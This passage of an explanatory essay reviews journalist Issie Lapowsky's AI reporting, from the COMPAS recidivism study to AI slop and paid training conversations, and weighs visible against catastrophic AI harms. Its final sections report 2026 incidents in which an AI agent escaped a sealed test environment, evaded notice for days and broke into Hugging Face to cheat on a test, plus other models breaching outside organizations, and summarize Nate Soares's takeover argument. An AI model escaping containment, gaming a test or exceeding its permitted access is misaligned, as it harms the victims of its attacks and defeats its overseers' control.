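Section 230 gives this argument some support. Schonander and MacCarthy, who want an AI law, acknowledge that the exemption is widely credited with making the modern internet possible. They also blame it for letting platforms become sources of disinformation, extremism and risks to children's mental health. But Congress passed Section 230 in the early days of the commercial internet, so it is not an example of waiting.

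FOSTA is better evidence for caution. Brookings treats the law as a source of mistakes to learn from. It led Craigslist to close its personal ads within days of the vote in Congress, even to people who had used them lawfully, because the company didn't want to risk the whole site over what a few users might post.

Some opponents of regulation would object to a bill no matter how much time and evidence Congress had. *Terrible Tech Bills from the 117th Congress*, from the free-market think tank CEI, attacks a 2022 antitrust bill that would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products. It argues that a practice acceptable offline is no more worrying online, and it quotes an analyst who found it hard to imagine any amendment that would make the bill acceptable.

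The case for waiting is strongest when lawmakers don't yet know which harms will matter and can learn by watching, so it doesn't fit well with the moratorium on state laws. Supporters of a single national standard are right that fifty sets of rules would be a burden, especially for small companies that can't afford the lawyers to deal with them all. But if Congress wants to see how AI rules work before it writes its own, it could watch the states, and a ten-year ban on enforcing their laws would have left it with much less to learn from.

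## How she treats AI risk and safety claims

Much of Lapowsky's reporting on AI examines how it affects people in practice. She has written about software that courts already use, machine-generated posts on Facebook, and people who sell their conversations to train AI. She is not known to have written about catastrophic AI risk, but that is weak evidence of what she thinks about it.

### Software that predicts crime

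Lapowsky was writing about the harms of predictive software almost five years before ChatGPT. Her 2018 Wired article, *Crime-Predicting Algorithms May Not Fare Much Better Than Untrained Humans*, is about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts use these estimates to help decide who gets bail and who goes to jail.

While a student at Dartmouth College, Julia Dressel noticed that hardly anyone had checked the assumption that the software predicted better than humans. She and her computer science professor, Hany Farid, selected 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose later records were public. They recruited about 400 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted who would reoffend. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex, current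 charge and number of earlier convictions, but not race.

The participants were right 67 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. About 20 participants judged each defendant, and the researchers used the majority's answer to calculate the 67 percent. Individuals averaged about 62 percent, slightly worse than the software. None of these scores is impressive, since someone who predicted that no defendant would reoffend would have been right slightly more than half the time.

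Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that COMPAS was "no more accurate or fair" than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also nearly matched it with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions. The COMPAS questionnaire collects 137 pieces of information, though its maker, Equivant, said the program uses only six of them to make predictions.

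The study found similar racial gaps in the participants' and the software's predictions. Participants wrongly predicted that 37 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 27 percent of white defendants who did not. For COMPAS, the figures were 40 and 25 percent. The participants didn't know the defendants' race, but Lapowsky explains in her own voice that facts such as the number of convictions can act as proxies for it.

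She states other opinions in the article, including that the American criminal justice system "couldn't get much less fair", that technology had "lured" cities and states with its promises, and that the industry is "notoriously secretive" about its models. But she doesn't say what courts should do. Farid told her that courts should consider the result when deciding how much weight to give the software. Dressel went further in Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), saying that the entire use of such tools in courtrooms "should be called into question".

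Low (2018) condensed this article in a blog post, *A Popular Crime-Predicting Algorithm Doesnt Perform Better Than Random, Untrained Humans*, under the words "Issie Lapowsky reports". The post includes Dressel's remark about the assumption that algorithms are "inherently superior" but drops the quotation marks and Dressel's name, so Lapowsky appears to be making the criticism herself.

Lapowsky had asked whether the algorithms were really any better than humans, and later research suggests that they sometimes are. In 2020, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the earlier study's experiment and got almost the same result, with 64 percent accuracy for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. But with other sets of defendants, the algorithms did better than people. The gap was widest when participants did not learn after each guess whether they had been right, which is closer to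 a judge's situation. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

### Slop, scraping and paid conversation

Her Bloomberg article *Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet, After All* (2025) is about a more diffuse harm. It starts from the "dead internet theory", a conspiracy theory that AI chatter has replaced nearly all human conversation online. Lapowsky rejects the conspiracy but writes that tools such as ChatGPT have made the theory look "downright prophetic".

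Much of her evidence comes from the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who studied more than 100 Facebook pages full of AI images. The pages had millions of followers combined. Some advertised miniature cows that didn't exist, and one caption about a first homemade cake appeared with images of 18 invented people, each with a different cake. Facebook's recommendation system showed DiResta more of this material as she looked at it.

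Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, describes the worst outcome in the article. If real people can't earn enough from advertising to keep their websites going, and their posts can't compete with slop, there will be less new human writing for people to read or AI models to learn from. Research suggests that models trained on the output of other models can deteriorate badly. Filippo Menczer, who studies bots at Indiana University, doubts it will come to that, because people will stop using products that fill up with junk and companies won't let this happen. Lapowsky herself replies, "That may be true. Then again", and describes a hugely popular Facebook picture of a bed with a fan in its headboard, which nobody could confidently identify as real or AI-generated.

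Lapowsky takes Allen's warning seriously but doesn't adopt the headline's claim. The "doomsday scenario" she mentions is the end of a useful internet, not the end of humanity.

The same article contains her clearest known comment on an AI company's safety rules. She reports OpenAI's findings that suspected North Korean criminals had used its models to invent résumés and references and get jobs at Western companies. She adds in parentheses that, "unsurprisingly", OpenAI says its policies prohibit this kind of fraud. She suggests with that word that a written policy is a poor guide to what people can actually do with the product. But it is one word about one policy, and it would be a stretch to read it as a judgment on whether OpenAI can control its models.

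She is blunter about the companies' motives. She writes that the technology giants' agendas often conflict with their users' interests, and that they are speeding up the change "whether the world is ready or not" as they race to dominate AI.

In the slop article, she is also concerned about where companies get training data, much of which they scrape from websites. After former President Jimmy Carter died, the combined traffic from scrapers and readers to a video of a 1980 debate slowed Wikimedia's services. Some publishers have responded with paywalls or paid deals, like the one between Axios and OpenAI that she examined a year later.

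In March 2026, Bloomberg published her article on Babel Audio, which pays strangers at least $17 an hour to record conversations and sells the recordings as training data. In a job advertisement, the company describes five-minute video calls in which two people get to know each other by talking about whatever comes up. The work is remote and freelance, and the company says thousands of people around the world do it.

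Unlike the owners of scraped websites, these workers agree to take part and are paid. But consent is harder to judge when the product is a conversation. People getting to know each other may mention their families, health or jobs, and a recording keeps their voices as well as these details. The speakers can't easily foresee what a model trained on the recording will do.

Similar work elsewhere can be more demanding. Gazetteer SF's *artificialize your intelligence for 25 an hour* describes Conduit, where participants exchange messages with a chatbot for two hours while wearing a heavy brain-scanning headset. One participant said the questions started with her hometown and profession but soon became invasive, including one about her regrets. Her complaint is not evidence about conditions at Babel.

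Lapowsky has written about who supplies the material for AI, and on what terms, in at least three recent articles. This subject fits the beat that Omidyar Network was paying her to cover in March 2026, though the slop article came out eight months before that funding began.

### Her part in TIME's list

Lapowsky wrote the profile of Clara Shih in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). Shih was then chief executive of Salesforce AI, part of a company that sells customer-management software. Other writers profiled Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Amodei siblings, who run Anthropic. Those profiles would be the most natural place to discuss catastrophic risk, but the fact that Lapowsky didn't write them means little, since editors commonly divide up the work on such lists.

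The list could also lead readers to credit Lapowsky with another writer's work. A library catalogue names her as one of 18 joint authors of the print entry on Rumman Chowdhury, but that shared credit doesn't show that she wrote any of it. Bias and safety testing are both central to the entry. Perrigo, Campbell and colleagues (2023) describe how Chowdhury helped organize a public event, backed by the Biden administration, to find flaws in AI systems by attacking them on purpose. They add that Chowdhury had earlier led research at Twitter showing that its AI disproportionately boosted right-wing news sources.

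### What she has said about catastrophic risk

A limited search found no article, interview or post in which Lapowsky discusses human extinction, the loss of control over AI, or alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. It also found no examination by her of Anthropic's safety promises, or of OpenAI's beyond that one aside about fraud. She writes for many outlets, so she may have touched on these subjects somewhere.

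Lapowsky's silence isn't evidence of disbelief, because she may worry about the danger without having anything new to report. She has also written about a related subject in her profile of Jake Sullivan, which includes the chip controls meant to slow China's progress toward the most powerful AI.

### Visible harms or catastrophic ones?

Journalists and researchers disagree about whether AI coverage should focus on harms people can already see or on a possible catastrophe.

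Reporters who prefer to cover visible harms can point to the COMPAS story. A reporter can find a defendant whom the software misjudged, obtain the records and ask the company for an explanation. Others can then check the work, as a second team did here within about two years. Nobody can do the same for a forecast that AI will take over the world, and AI companies may benefit if the public thinks their products are immensely powerful. The people whom AI harms now are also often easy to ignore. When Lapowsky wrote about COMPAS, American local jails held more than 600,000 people, the vast majority of whom had not been convicted.

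The case for covering catastrophic risk is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A court can stop using COMPAS, and Facebook can recommend fewer fake cakes, but no later investigation would help if AI killed most people or permanently took control from them. Even a fairly small chance of this would deserve a lot of attention before the harm was visible.

In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Nate Soares explains how AI might go rogue. Soares runs a nonprofit concerned with this risk and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says companies can train an AI to complete a task, but it may do so in a way they never wanted. Resources such as computing power, energy and people willing to help are useful for almost any task, and Soares expects more capable systems to seize them and eventually replace humans as the smartest species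 on the planet. He thinks alignment is an engineering problem that people can solve, but that companies racing against each other and against China won't leave enough time, so he wants a global agreement to slow down.

An AI that cheats on a task is far from one that takes over, and the argument depends on capabilities growing faster than people learn to control them. Critics have a good reason to question that assumption. The charge that such warnings are hype is weaker, because a warning can be good publicity and still be true, and Soares is asking for slower development, which would cost the leading companies money.

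Some journalists don't choose a side on AI. Derek Thompson writes that those who fear AI are right about its risks, enthusiasts are right about its promise, and skeptics are right that both groups can exaggerate. He tries to let his readers hear from all three. This is sensible for a columnist who writes about AI constantly, but a freelancer who publishes a few long articles a year has to leave most subjects out.

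### The break-ins of 2026

The dispute changed in the summer of 2026, when some evidence about loss of control appeared. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a sophisticated cyberattack to the FBI. The attacker was an agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own, running on two OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing its hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment. The agent found flaws that the staff had missed, got onto the internet and went unnoticed for days. It then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

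Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations. LawAI (2026), a research group on AI law, lists Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among the others that announced containment failures that summer.

These incidents show that capable models can leave a test environment and attack real companies without anyone telling them to. They don't show that AI will destroy humanity, and The Star's article calls the damage relatively harmless, but they make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. A reporter could now investigate it with the methods Lapowsky used on COMPAS, because there is a victim to interview and a company to question.

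The incidents also weaken the idea that attention to one kind of harm must take attention away from the other. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. Such a rule would help people whose systems an AI agent has already attacked and give early warning of something worse.

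The Star's reprint of a New York Times article carries no byline. The article's writer had met Soares in May but written nothing about his argument. The writer explained that "other issues seemed more pressing", including mass unemployment and the politics of data centers, and that writing about an existential threat had seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst. The writer changed their mind because of the break-ins.

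This admission shows that a journalist can pass over catastrophic risk for reasons other than having studied and rejected the argument, but not that Lapowsky had the same reasons or considered the subject at all. The timing of her own work is little more help. Her Axios article appeared only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and a long feature about local newsrooms would normally have been under way well before then.
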